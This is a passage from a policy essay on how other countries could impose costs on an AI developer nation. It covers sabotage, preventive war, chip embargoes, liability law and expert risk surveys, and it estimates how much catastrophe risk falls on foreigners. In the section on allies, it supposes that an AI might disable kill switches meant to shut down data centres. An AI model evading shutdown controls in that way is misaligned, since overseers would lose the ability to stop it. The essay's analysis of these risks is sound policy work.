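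Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to get them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Operators can switch off infected machines, restore an earlier copy of a model and start again. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other and both kept going, though these were a small number of invented scenarios.

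Threatening to delay an AI project does little to deter a government that expects the project to let it rule the world. Suppose the government values dominance at 100 and would lose 10 if saboteurs stopped the project for good. It will go ahead unless it thinks they have at least a 91% chance of succeeding. If it would also lose another 90 from attacks on its industry after the project failed, a 50% chance would be enough to deter it. Threats of wider punishment can therefore work where threats against data centres fail, but carrying them out could start a major war.

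The developer can also protect itself. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry more resilient to deter conflict and sustain progress. This would make an attack less tempting, but it would also remove one of the few ways a threatened country can harm the developer. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable.

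MIRI would move the limit much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Factories and data centres are easier to monitor than research, and stopping a project at that stage leaves time to negotiate. The earlier limit would also delay the benefits of advanced AI. MIRI already wanted such a halt, but its argument that late limits are hard to enforce doesn't depend on that preference.

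### Preventive war

A state that can't sabotage a rival's AI project might attack before the rival becomes too strong, though there are good reasons to doubt that it would. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over a seemingly harmless research project. They think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

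Karl Mueller argues in a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*) that leaders act on what they believe, which may be wrong. Fear that AI will soon be able to disarm a nuclear power might be enough to provoke an attack, even if AI could never do it. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so faster and more open progress might make war less likely. Miles Brundage replies that speed encourages everyone to cut corners on safety and security.

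The attacker might also be the developer nation. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that preventive attacks are more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. In August 2026 CNAS urged the American government to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such a war would add to the harm abroad, but retaliation could bring much of the harm to the developer nation.

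Either kind of war would harm bystanders too. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

### Withholding chips and machines

Countries might refuse to supply a data centre even if they would never bomb one. Several steps in making AI chips each depend on one to three companies, most of them outside the two developer nations. The table shows the companies' home countries alongside market shares from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains.

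| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits (extreme ultraviolet lithography) | ASML, 100% | Netherlands |
| Joining processors and memory (advanced packaging) | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Chip-design software | Three companies, 74% | Mostly United States |

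An embargo would cut off a developer's supply of new chips but leave its existing ones running. If its computing power would otherwise double every year, an embargo would leave it with half as much as planned after one year and an eighth after three. An embargo would therefore hurt the developer most if it began years before superintelligence, when governments would have the least evidence of danger, and would hardly matter if it began in the last few months.

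Estimates of how long replacement would take differ. Amadori and colleagues expected the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's view that China's self-sufficiency in chips is "years if not decades away". The United States should need less time because it has Intel and Micron, and because TSMC has already built factories in Arizona. Both countries would find ASML harder to replace. AI that could do engineering well might shorten all these timelines.

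An embargo can also defeat its own purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a game-theoretic model in which overly strict controls push the target to develop its own technology faster, while lax ones let it buy through intermediaries.

The suppliers also depend on one another. ASML's machines need German lasers and mirrors, and chipmakers need American software and Japanese chemicals. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, compares the system to the interlocking shields of a Roman formation, in which no single shield is enough. The United States controls parts of this system, so if it lost access to Dutch machines, it could stop the Dutch from making more.

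The Netherlands has already experienced this kind of pressure. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* used interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials to study negotiations over exports of chipmaking machines, and found that ASML on its own gives the Netherlands little leverage. ASML is the only maker of an essential machine, so a country with a less important company can expect even less. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for defence, which makes a threat to stop supplying it hard to believe.

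China has had more success. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which American car and weapons makers need, and the United States lowered some tariffs in the truce that followed. China was large enough to withstand American retaliation and didn't depend on American protection.

Losing foreign customers would hurt AI companies too. Brookings expects capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026, and the companies have to earn that money back. Alphabet makes about half its revenue outside the United States. If the European Union closed its market to them, investors would notice long before any disaster. But a country that boycotts the best AI also makes its own companies less productive, and the threat of a boycott would matter less to a developer that came to value power more than sales.

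Allies could also share less intelligence with the developer nation, vote against it in international bodies or refuse to host its military bases. These measures are easy to impose, and they do the most damage while the developer still needs help against a rival.

### Lost trade and finance

If a catastrophe ruins foreign economies, trade suffers even without any government decision, because people there buy fewer American or Chinese goods and companies there stop repaying loans.

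The United States exported about $3.2 trillion of goods and services in 2024, equal to about 4% of the rest of the world's output. If foreign output fell by $100 and foreigners cut their purchases in proportion, Americans would lose about $4 in sales. That is close to the $4.40 loss that would bring the relative burden to 1. The actual loss of income would be smaller, since some of the workers and factories would produce other things. China is more exposed because exports are about a fifth of its economy, compared with about a ninth of America's.

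But the figures measure only money. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people but buys about 1% of American goods exports, so a famine there could kill millions without noticeably affecting American trade.

The Asian financial crisis suggests that trade may not make a large country careful about causing harm abroad. In 1998 Indonesia's economy shrank by about 13% and South Korea's by about 5%, while the American economy grew by more than 4%. Imports became cheaper, and investors moved money to the United States because it seemed safe. The greater danger to the United States came through financial links. After Russia defaulted that August, a large American hedge fund came so close to collapse that the Federal Reserve organised a rescue by private banks.

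For a developer nation, losing imports that have no substitute is a greater danger than losing sales abroad. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories could hold back American AI for years and disrupt every industry that uses advanced chips. This dependence gives a developer nation a reason to protect its suppliers, but that reason would disappear if the nation learned to make everything it needs with its own robots.

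### Can a country be made to pay?

International law has long held countries responsible for some of the damage abroad that begins on their territory. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no country may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury of this kind to another, and Canada paid compensation.

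Courts have held that countries have a duty to take reasonable care to prevent significant cross-border harm. A country can breach this duty by failing to regulate a dangerous private company, but an accident alone doesn't prove a breach. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty covers damage to the climate and that a country that breaches it can owe reparation. No international court has applied this duty to AI.

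A claim over harm from AI would probably depend on what the government knew and did. If American officials tested a model before its release, found that it could help someone start an epidemic and did nothing, other countries could argue that the harm was foreseeable and that the government could have prevented it. Refusing to look at an obvious danger is also a failure of care, though a government might be tempted to test less so that it knew less.

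In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics writes that legal claims are hard to prove because even a model's developer often can't explain its output, and several companies may have changed the model. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

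Jurisdiction is another obstacle, since courts have to decide which country's law applies and whether they can hear the case. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but he never did. He knew which company's model had harmed him, whereas victims of a cyberattack carried out with a downloaded model may not know who attacked them or which model was used.

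Enforcement is weakest against the developer nations. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both countries have consented, and the United Nations Security Council is responsible for enforcing its judgments. In 1986 the court ordered the United States to compensate Nicaragua for supporting rebels and mining its harbours. The United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance and never paid. China, which also has a veto, rejected another tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

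### Agreeing on compensation in advance

Agreeing on a compensation fund before an accident avoids some of these disputes. A global planner would much prefer compensation to sabotage or embargoes, because it moves the original loss to the country or company that caused it instead of adding new losses.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* identifies nuclear power as the closest model. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty among mostly European countries, the operator of a reactor is liable for an accident even if nobody proves it was at fault. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, its government at least €500 million more, and the member countries another €300 million. Victims bring all their claims in one place.

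These sums would be tiny for an AI catastrophe. If all €1.5 billion went to the families of people killed in a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, they would receive about €68 per death. The conventions also bind only the countries that join them. The Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris Convention nor its United Nations counterpart when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to the European countries where fallout contaminated farmland. China still has not joined either.

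The nuclear model also requires deciding who the operator is. Holding the company that sells the final product liable could ruin a start-up in a poor country for a developer's mistake in California. Holding the original developer liable might discourage it from releasing open models. Tran considers it close to impossible in practice to allocate responsibility along such a chain.

No-fault funds have worked for smaller harms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international scheme compensated people in poorer countries who suffered serious side effects from donated vaccines, without making them prove negligence. An equivalent for AI would help individual victims, but if governments financed it, taxpayers would cover losses while companies kept the profits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* reports that few scholars want states to pay for everything, except where a government is deeply involved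 in the risky activity or directly benefits from it. A national project to build superintelligence would fit that exception.

A 1972 treaty sets a precedent for making countries liable without proof of fault. It covers damage on the ground from objects launched into space, including private launches. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid only 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed, although nobody doubted whose satellite it was.

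### Who can impose a cost?

| | Rival developer | Rich allies | Most poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or attack | Strong | Some ability, little will | Very weak |
| Withholding supplies or markets | Strong for some materials | Strong if they act together | Weak |
| Lost trade and finance | Large | Large | Small |
| Legal claims | Weak | Moderate, against companies | Weak |

European regulators can fine an American company and seize its local assets if it doesn't pay, which is why rich allies have a higher rating for legal claims in the table. Ghana could pass a similar law, but a company that disliked it could leave.

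Poor countries do have some power. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries such as India and Brazil could influence dangerous AI development because they might host important data centres and because their workers rate the answers used to train models. They also expect large coalitions of such countries to matter in writing international rules, as such coalitions did when they argued that public health should come before drug patents.

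The argument about workers has weakened since 2023, because developers increasingly train models with the help of other AIs. A government that hosts a data centre has more influence, since it can cut the power or inspect the building, but a company can choose another country before it builds. Coalitions look more durable, but they can take decades to get results. Small island states first asked for international help with losses from climate change in 1991, and countries did not agree to create a fund until 2022. Early pledges to the fund came to less than $1 billion, and the United States left its board in 2025.

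AI itself could provide a more frightening kind of leverage. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI but worries that AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. People in a ruined country might then be able to hurt the developer nation. The threat would be a poor deterrent, because no government could control it or promise to call it off in exchange for better behaviour.

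### If the leader no longer needs anyone

A state with a decisive advantage could defend its data centres, make its own chips, live without foreign customers and disregard every court. The reactions described here would therefore work best against a careless company or in a limited disaster, and least well against a state that subordinates other nations, where the harm abroad could be greatest.

Threatened states can reply that they would act before another country gained a decisive advantage. Until then, that country's data centres would be vulnerable and it would probably still need imported chips. The work of turning AGI into power, which CNAS stressed, would give threatened states more time. If Fearon's argument is correct, nuclear powers would have even longer, because no lead in AI would let another country invade them safely.

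Acting first requires noticing the danger in time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says China can probably follow technical developments inside American projects, since American companies are unlikely to keep its spies out. But influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore know what an American company was building and still not feel threatened until it was too late to act.

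Allies have a harder problem, because they would be acting against their own protector. They could promise to keep supplying chips in return for access to the best AI, but the United States might break the agreement once it had superintelligence and no longer needed their chips. Forethought suggests that allies demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if they lost access. The United States would have to accept this while it still needed the chips, and the switches would have to keep working against an AI that might be able to disable them. The switches would also be an obvious target for terrorists and hostile governments.

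Early action does less damage and is more likely to work, but there is less evidence to justify it. A government that cut off chips five years before superintelligence would anger an ally, lose export income and perhaps be wrong about the danger. If it waited until the danger was obvious, it might have only months left, and only sabotage or war might be fast enough. Most countries could do neither and would depend on a few rivals and allies to act early, and those states could stop as soon as they had secured terms for themselves.

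## Estimating how much of the total risk is external

Combining the outcomes into one total requires giving each a probability and measuring its harm on a common scale. No published study appears to have done this for AI, so the calculation below uses illustrative inputs to show what the answer depends on, and is not a forecast. Governments have more experience with a similar question in climate change, where they estimate how much of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide falls on the country that emits it.

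### The American share of climate damage

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used it to judge whether rules that cut emissions are worth their cost. At first each department chose its own figures. One fuel-economy rule used estimates of $2 per ton for damage inside the United States and $33 per ton for damage worldwide.

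The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) recommended using the worldwide social cost of carbon and estimated the American part at 7 to 23% of it. The lower end came from FUND, an economic model that adds up separate kinds of damage in sixteen regions and attributes 7 to 10% of the total to the United States. The upper end came from assuming that every country loses the same fraction of its income, which makes the American share of the damage equal to the American share of world output.

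FUND's figure is lower partly because vulnerability falls as income rises in the model, and because moderate warming prevents some deaths from cold in North America. Under both methods, the average American still bears more of the monetary damage than the average person worldwide, since Americans were less than 5% of the world's population. The group considered giving more weight to a dollar lost in a poor country, which would have lowered the American share, but decided against it for domestic rules.

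The group called its range "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative". It saw no reason why the American share should stay constant over time. It also pointed out that FUND omitted damage abroad that later affects the United States through migration or political instability.

In 2017 the US government began counting only damage inside the United States when it estimated the social cost of carbon. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the estimate for a ton emitted in 2020 fell from $50 to $7. The government also began using a 7% discount rate, which lowers the estimate further, but both of these figures use a 3% rate, so the whole sevenfold drop comes from leaving out damage abroad.

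Critics replied that $7 was too low even for a government that cared only about Americans. Climate damage abroad hurts Americans who live or own property there, disrupts trade and can destabilise other countries. Other governments may also cut emissions in return for American cuts, which protects Americans too. *Economic Damages from Climate Change to U.S. Populations* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025) puts the damage to Americans at $31 to $85 for a ton emitted in 2030, compared with $8 in the government's earlier estimate. Part of the increase comes from a lower discount rate and part from newer evidence on lost output and on deaths from heat and cold. The new figures still leave out most of the effects that reach Americans through other countries.

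Estimates for individual countries depend just as much on the method. Some researchers have used a statistical model by Burke and colleagues, which estimates that India suffers about a fifth of the world's damage from warming and the United States about a ninth, while Russia and Canada benefit. According to *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026), this model is misspecified and overstates the damage in hot countries while understating it in cold ones.

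American courts have mostly favoured the worldwide figure. *Responses to Misguided Concerns*, a defence of that figure, cites a 2016 appeals court ruling that agencies may use it and a 2020 ruling that struck down a regulation because the agency had counted only domestic damage. But when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, it left the cost of emissions out of its analysis, even the cost to Americans.

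The EPA argued that repealing vehicle emission standards would change global temperature too little to matter given the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* responds that small changes from many policies add up, and estimates that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles would cost $700 billion or more by 2050. A government could apply the EPA's argument to AI, because any single model release adds little to the total risk, and nobody knows how large that total is.

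### What experts think the probabilities are

The main evidence on AI catastrophes is expert opinion, whereas climate economists can start from measured temperatures and harvests. The broadest recent collection of expert opinion is a survey by Saeri and colleagues. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

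For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, looking five years ahead. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The table shows the average probability they gave the highest severity level for the four risks with the most severe expected harm.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical, cost-effective safeguards |
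|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

These figures may be less alarming than they look, because the highest level covers a huge range. It begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and at $7 million per life, $100 billion equals only about 14,000 deaths. Experts would have put their points in this level whether they were thinking of an expensive cyberattack or of extinction.

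Saeri and colleagues also describe several likely biases. Their experts know about AI risks but have no record of accurate forecasting, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. Of the experts, 79% were from Europe or North America, so few came from the countries with the least power over AI.

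The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a much stricter definition. The institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median answers depended heavily on how capable AI becomes by 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
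| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They also expected victims to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, and $46 billion if it is slow. The difference is useful evidence of how much AI adds to these losses, but it mostly covers American victims, so it is little help in estimating misuse abroad.

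The most widely cited figure for extinction comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. People at a public Harvard event on the subject gave a median of around 50% to a similar question, probably in large part because worried people were more likely to attend.

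None of these surveys includes a question about how likely one nation is to subordinate the others. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, concentration of power includes companies and small groups that gain power within a single country. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about a 25% chance that two more of the largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid, but an authoritarian country may not dominate any other country.

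*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds two general reasons for caution. Experts' answers change considerably with the wording of a question, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. When a 2025 survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematics problems) by 2040, a quarter of them put the chance at about 80% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

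### Why these figures cannot be added

The estimates of 5% from the AI researchers, 10% from the Forecasting Research Institute and 21% from Saeri and colleagues can't be added to get the total risk, because an extinction would count in all three. They also cover different periods. The first has no end date, the second runs to 2100 and the third to 2030.

Ezra Karger, who helped run an earlier forecasting tournament, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that it asked separately about extinction and about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of people within five years. For AI catastrophes by 2030, the tournament produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35%. Different definitions could explain most of the gap between these estimates and the 21% from Saeri and colleagues, since the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths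 instead of 1 million.

Adding figures from a single survey can be just as misleading. Saeri and colleagues found that 18 of their 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Those chances add up to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks are not independent, and some describe the same event. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the combined probability.

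Expected harms are easier to combine than probabilities. Expected harms can be added even when the events are related, as long as no death or loss is counted twice.

### An illustrative total

In this example, the developer nation has 4% of the world's people, and extinction counts as a harm of 1, meaning everyone loses the rest of their life. The table multiplies each outcome's probability by its harm per person worldwide, then by its relative burden, to get the expected harm per person in the developer nation.

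| Outcome | Probability | Harm per person worldwide | Expected harm worldwide | Relative burden | Expected harm in the developer nation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 1 | 0.0500 | 1 | 0.0500 |
| Regional disaster | 10% | 0.02 | 0.0020 | 0.5 | 0.0010 |
| Misuse abroad | 20% | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 0.00004 |
| Subordination | 10% | 0.192 | 0.0192 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.0716 | | 0.0510 |

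The regional disaster is as bad as 165 million deaths, more than seven times the toll of COVID-19, and the misuse is as bad as about 16 million deaths. Under subordination, people outside the developer nation each lose a fifth of the value of their remaining life and people inside it lose nothing, so the average loss worldwide is 0.192 of the value of a person's remaining life.

The average person in the world can expect to lose about 7.2% of a life, and the average person in the developer nation about 5.1%. The two measures are then

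Unshared portion = 1 − 0.0510/0.0716 ≈ 29%

Foreign share = 1 − 0.04 × 0.0510/0.0716 ≈ 97%

Suppose a safety measure reduced all four risks by the same proportion. If the whole world shared its cost equally, a purely self-interested developer nation would accept a price 71% as high as the global planner would. If the nation had to pay alone, it would accept only about 3% of the planner's price. For a country of China's size, the same inputs give an unshared portion of 26% and a foreign share of 87%.

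Few real measures reduce every risk equally, so the 29% figure is a poor estimate for any particular measure. The unshared portion is zero for a measure that only prevents extinction and 100% for one that only prevents subordination. Subordination accounts for 93% of the unshared harm in the table.

The inputs vary in quality, and the subordination figures have the weakest support. The 5% for extinction matches the researchers' median, although their question also covered a permanent loss of human power. The relative burden of 0.5 for the regional disaster is at the low end of the range that seemed plausible for large pandemics. The 20% loss under subordination is higher than the 1 to 10% that seemed reasonable under a self-interested leader. It would be the right average if there were about a one in six chance of a leader so cruel that foreigners lost everything, and a 5% loss otherwise.

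### Which inputs change the answer

| Change to the inputs | Foreign share | Unshared portion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 29% |
| Subordination costs each foreigner 0.02 instead of 0.2 | 96% | 6% |
| Extinction has a 0.5% probability | 99% | 77% |
| Both of these changes | 97% | 35% |
| Extinction has a 16.2% probability | 96% | 11% |
| Regional disaster has a relative burden of 1.5 | 97% | 26% |
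| Misuse abroad is twice as likely | 97% | 29% |

The foreign share barely moves. The unshared portion ranges from 6 to 77%, and almost all of that range comes from two numbers, the expected harm from extinction (E) and from subordination (S). Ignoring the smaller outcomes, the unshared portion is roughly

S / (S + E)

The unshared portion of the risk reaches one half here when the extinction probability is about 2%. After forecasters and AI specialists with opposing views spent weeks discussing the risk, the worried group still put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Using those figures as the extinction probability gives unshared portions of 9% and 90%.

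Even within a single survey, the mean and median can differ widely. The 16.2% in the table is the mean from the 2023 survey whose median was 5%. The mean may be worth using because expected harm is itself an average and the high answers might be right, but a few careless or extreme answers can raise it a great deal.

Anyone unsure about the inputs should average the harms before calculating the unshared portion. If the probability of extinction is equally likely to be 0.5% or 9.5%, the unshared portion is 77% in the first case and 18% in the second, for an average of 47%. That average is misleading because it weights the two cases equally, even though far more harm is at stake in the second. Averaging the harms first gives the original 29%.

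Better alignment could raise the unshared portion while making everybody safer. If it lowered the chance of extinction from 5% to 1% and raised the chance of subordination from 10% to 15%, total expected harm would fall by 42%, but the unshared portion would rise from 29% to 73%. People abroad would be better off, although a much larger share of the remaining risk would fall only on them. A high unshared portion therefore indicates conflicting interests and can occur even when total risk is fairly low.

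### Counting future generations

So far the calculation includes only people alive today. If it also counted 99 future generations as large as the present one, extinction, which everyone shares, would be 100 times as bad. If subordination ended with the present generation, the unshared portion of the expected harm would then drop from 29% to 0.4%.

If subordination lasted just as long, it would also be 100 times as bad, and the unshared portion would be 28%, almost what it was at the start. If each generation had an even chance of ending subordination, it would last two generations on average, and the unshared portion would still be below 1%. Longtermists therefore have little reason to worry about the unshared portion if they expect every empire to fall eventually, but as much reason as anyone else if they think AI could make an empire permanent.

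### Gains for the leader and harm that returns

The table assumes that the developer nation gains nothing from dominating others. If each of its citizens gained a tenth of what each foreigner lost, the unshared portion would increase only from 29% to 31%. In Jones's model with γ = 2, unlimited wealth raises an American's wellbeing by a sixth, and even a gain that large would increase the unshared portion to only about 52%.

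The citizens might instead be harmed by their own country's victory. If a small group seized power in half of the cases and treated its fellow citizens as badly as it treated foreigners, the unshared portion would fall to 15%.

Harm that returns from abroad also lowers the unshared portion, so the criticism of the $7 carbon figure applies to AI too. Suppose the developer nation suffered 2 units of harm through lost trade, retaliation or sabotage for every 100 units that subordination caused abroad. Because its population is so much smaller than the rest of the world's, each of its people would lose about half as much as the average foreigner, and the unshared portion would drop to 16%.

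However, a country with a decisive advantage could prevent most retaliation. If harm from foreign reactions raised the relative burdens of the regional disaster and misuse to 1 but left that of subordination at zero, 27% of the total risk would still be external. Foreign reactions reduce the external share much more if they can deter or punish an attempt at dominance than if they only follow smaller disasters.

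### Risk that a rival would have created anyway

A government can also object that if it stopped, its rival would still create most of the danger. Suppose two countries each independently have an 80% chance of building superintelligence, and the first one built determines what happens to everyone and has a 10% chance of causing extinction. The risk is 8% if only one country tries and 9.6% if both do. Either country could truthfully say that it adds only 1.6 percentage points, although together they create all of the risk.

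The objection is weaker if the rival might well fail to build superintelligence. If each country had only a 10% chance of succeeding, the risk would be 1% with one country trying and 1.9% with two, so stopping either project would remove almost half the risk.

The same reasoning changes the estimate of who bears the harm. Suppose that if the United States stopped, China would continue, and the chance of extinction would be 4% instead of 5%. China would also have a 10% chance of dominating everyone else, the same chance the United States has in the original example. The next table shows how much expected harm the United States adds for each group by continuing.

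| Group | Share of the world's people | From extinction | From subordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 4% | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 17% | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Everyone else | 79% | +0.01 | 0 | +0.01 |
| World average | | +0.01 | +0.0026 | +0.0126 |

By continuing, the United States adds less than a fifth of the expected harm that the first calculation gave for these two outcomes, so the objection is right about the amount. But allowing for the rival also makes the American contribution much more external. Americans now benefit from continuing, because they avoid Chinese domination, while everybody else is worse off or no better. The relative burden of the added harm is about −0.8, and its unshared portion is 179%.

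If people in other countries would fare equally badly under American or Chinese dominance, they gain from an American halt only through the lower risk of extinction. A Japanese citizen who would suffer less under American dominance might prefer that the United States continue.

The result depends on how China would respond. Americans would gain from stopping alone if doing so cut the chance of extinction by more than two percentage points, which might happen if China were rushing mainly because it feared losing. Models of racing differ on this, and in some of them a leader that slows down in the wrong way increases the danger.

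The average American in this example has an expected loss, before counting any benefits of AI, of 0.05 if the United States continues and 0.06 if it stops alone, because stopping alone carries a 4% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of Chinese rule. If both countries stopped, the expected loss from these two outcomes would be zero. A government that cared only about Americans would refuse to stop alone but would have good reason to seek a verifiable agreement for both countries to stop.
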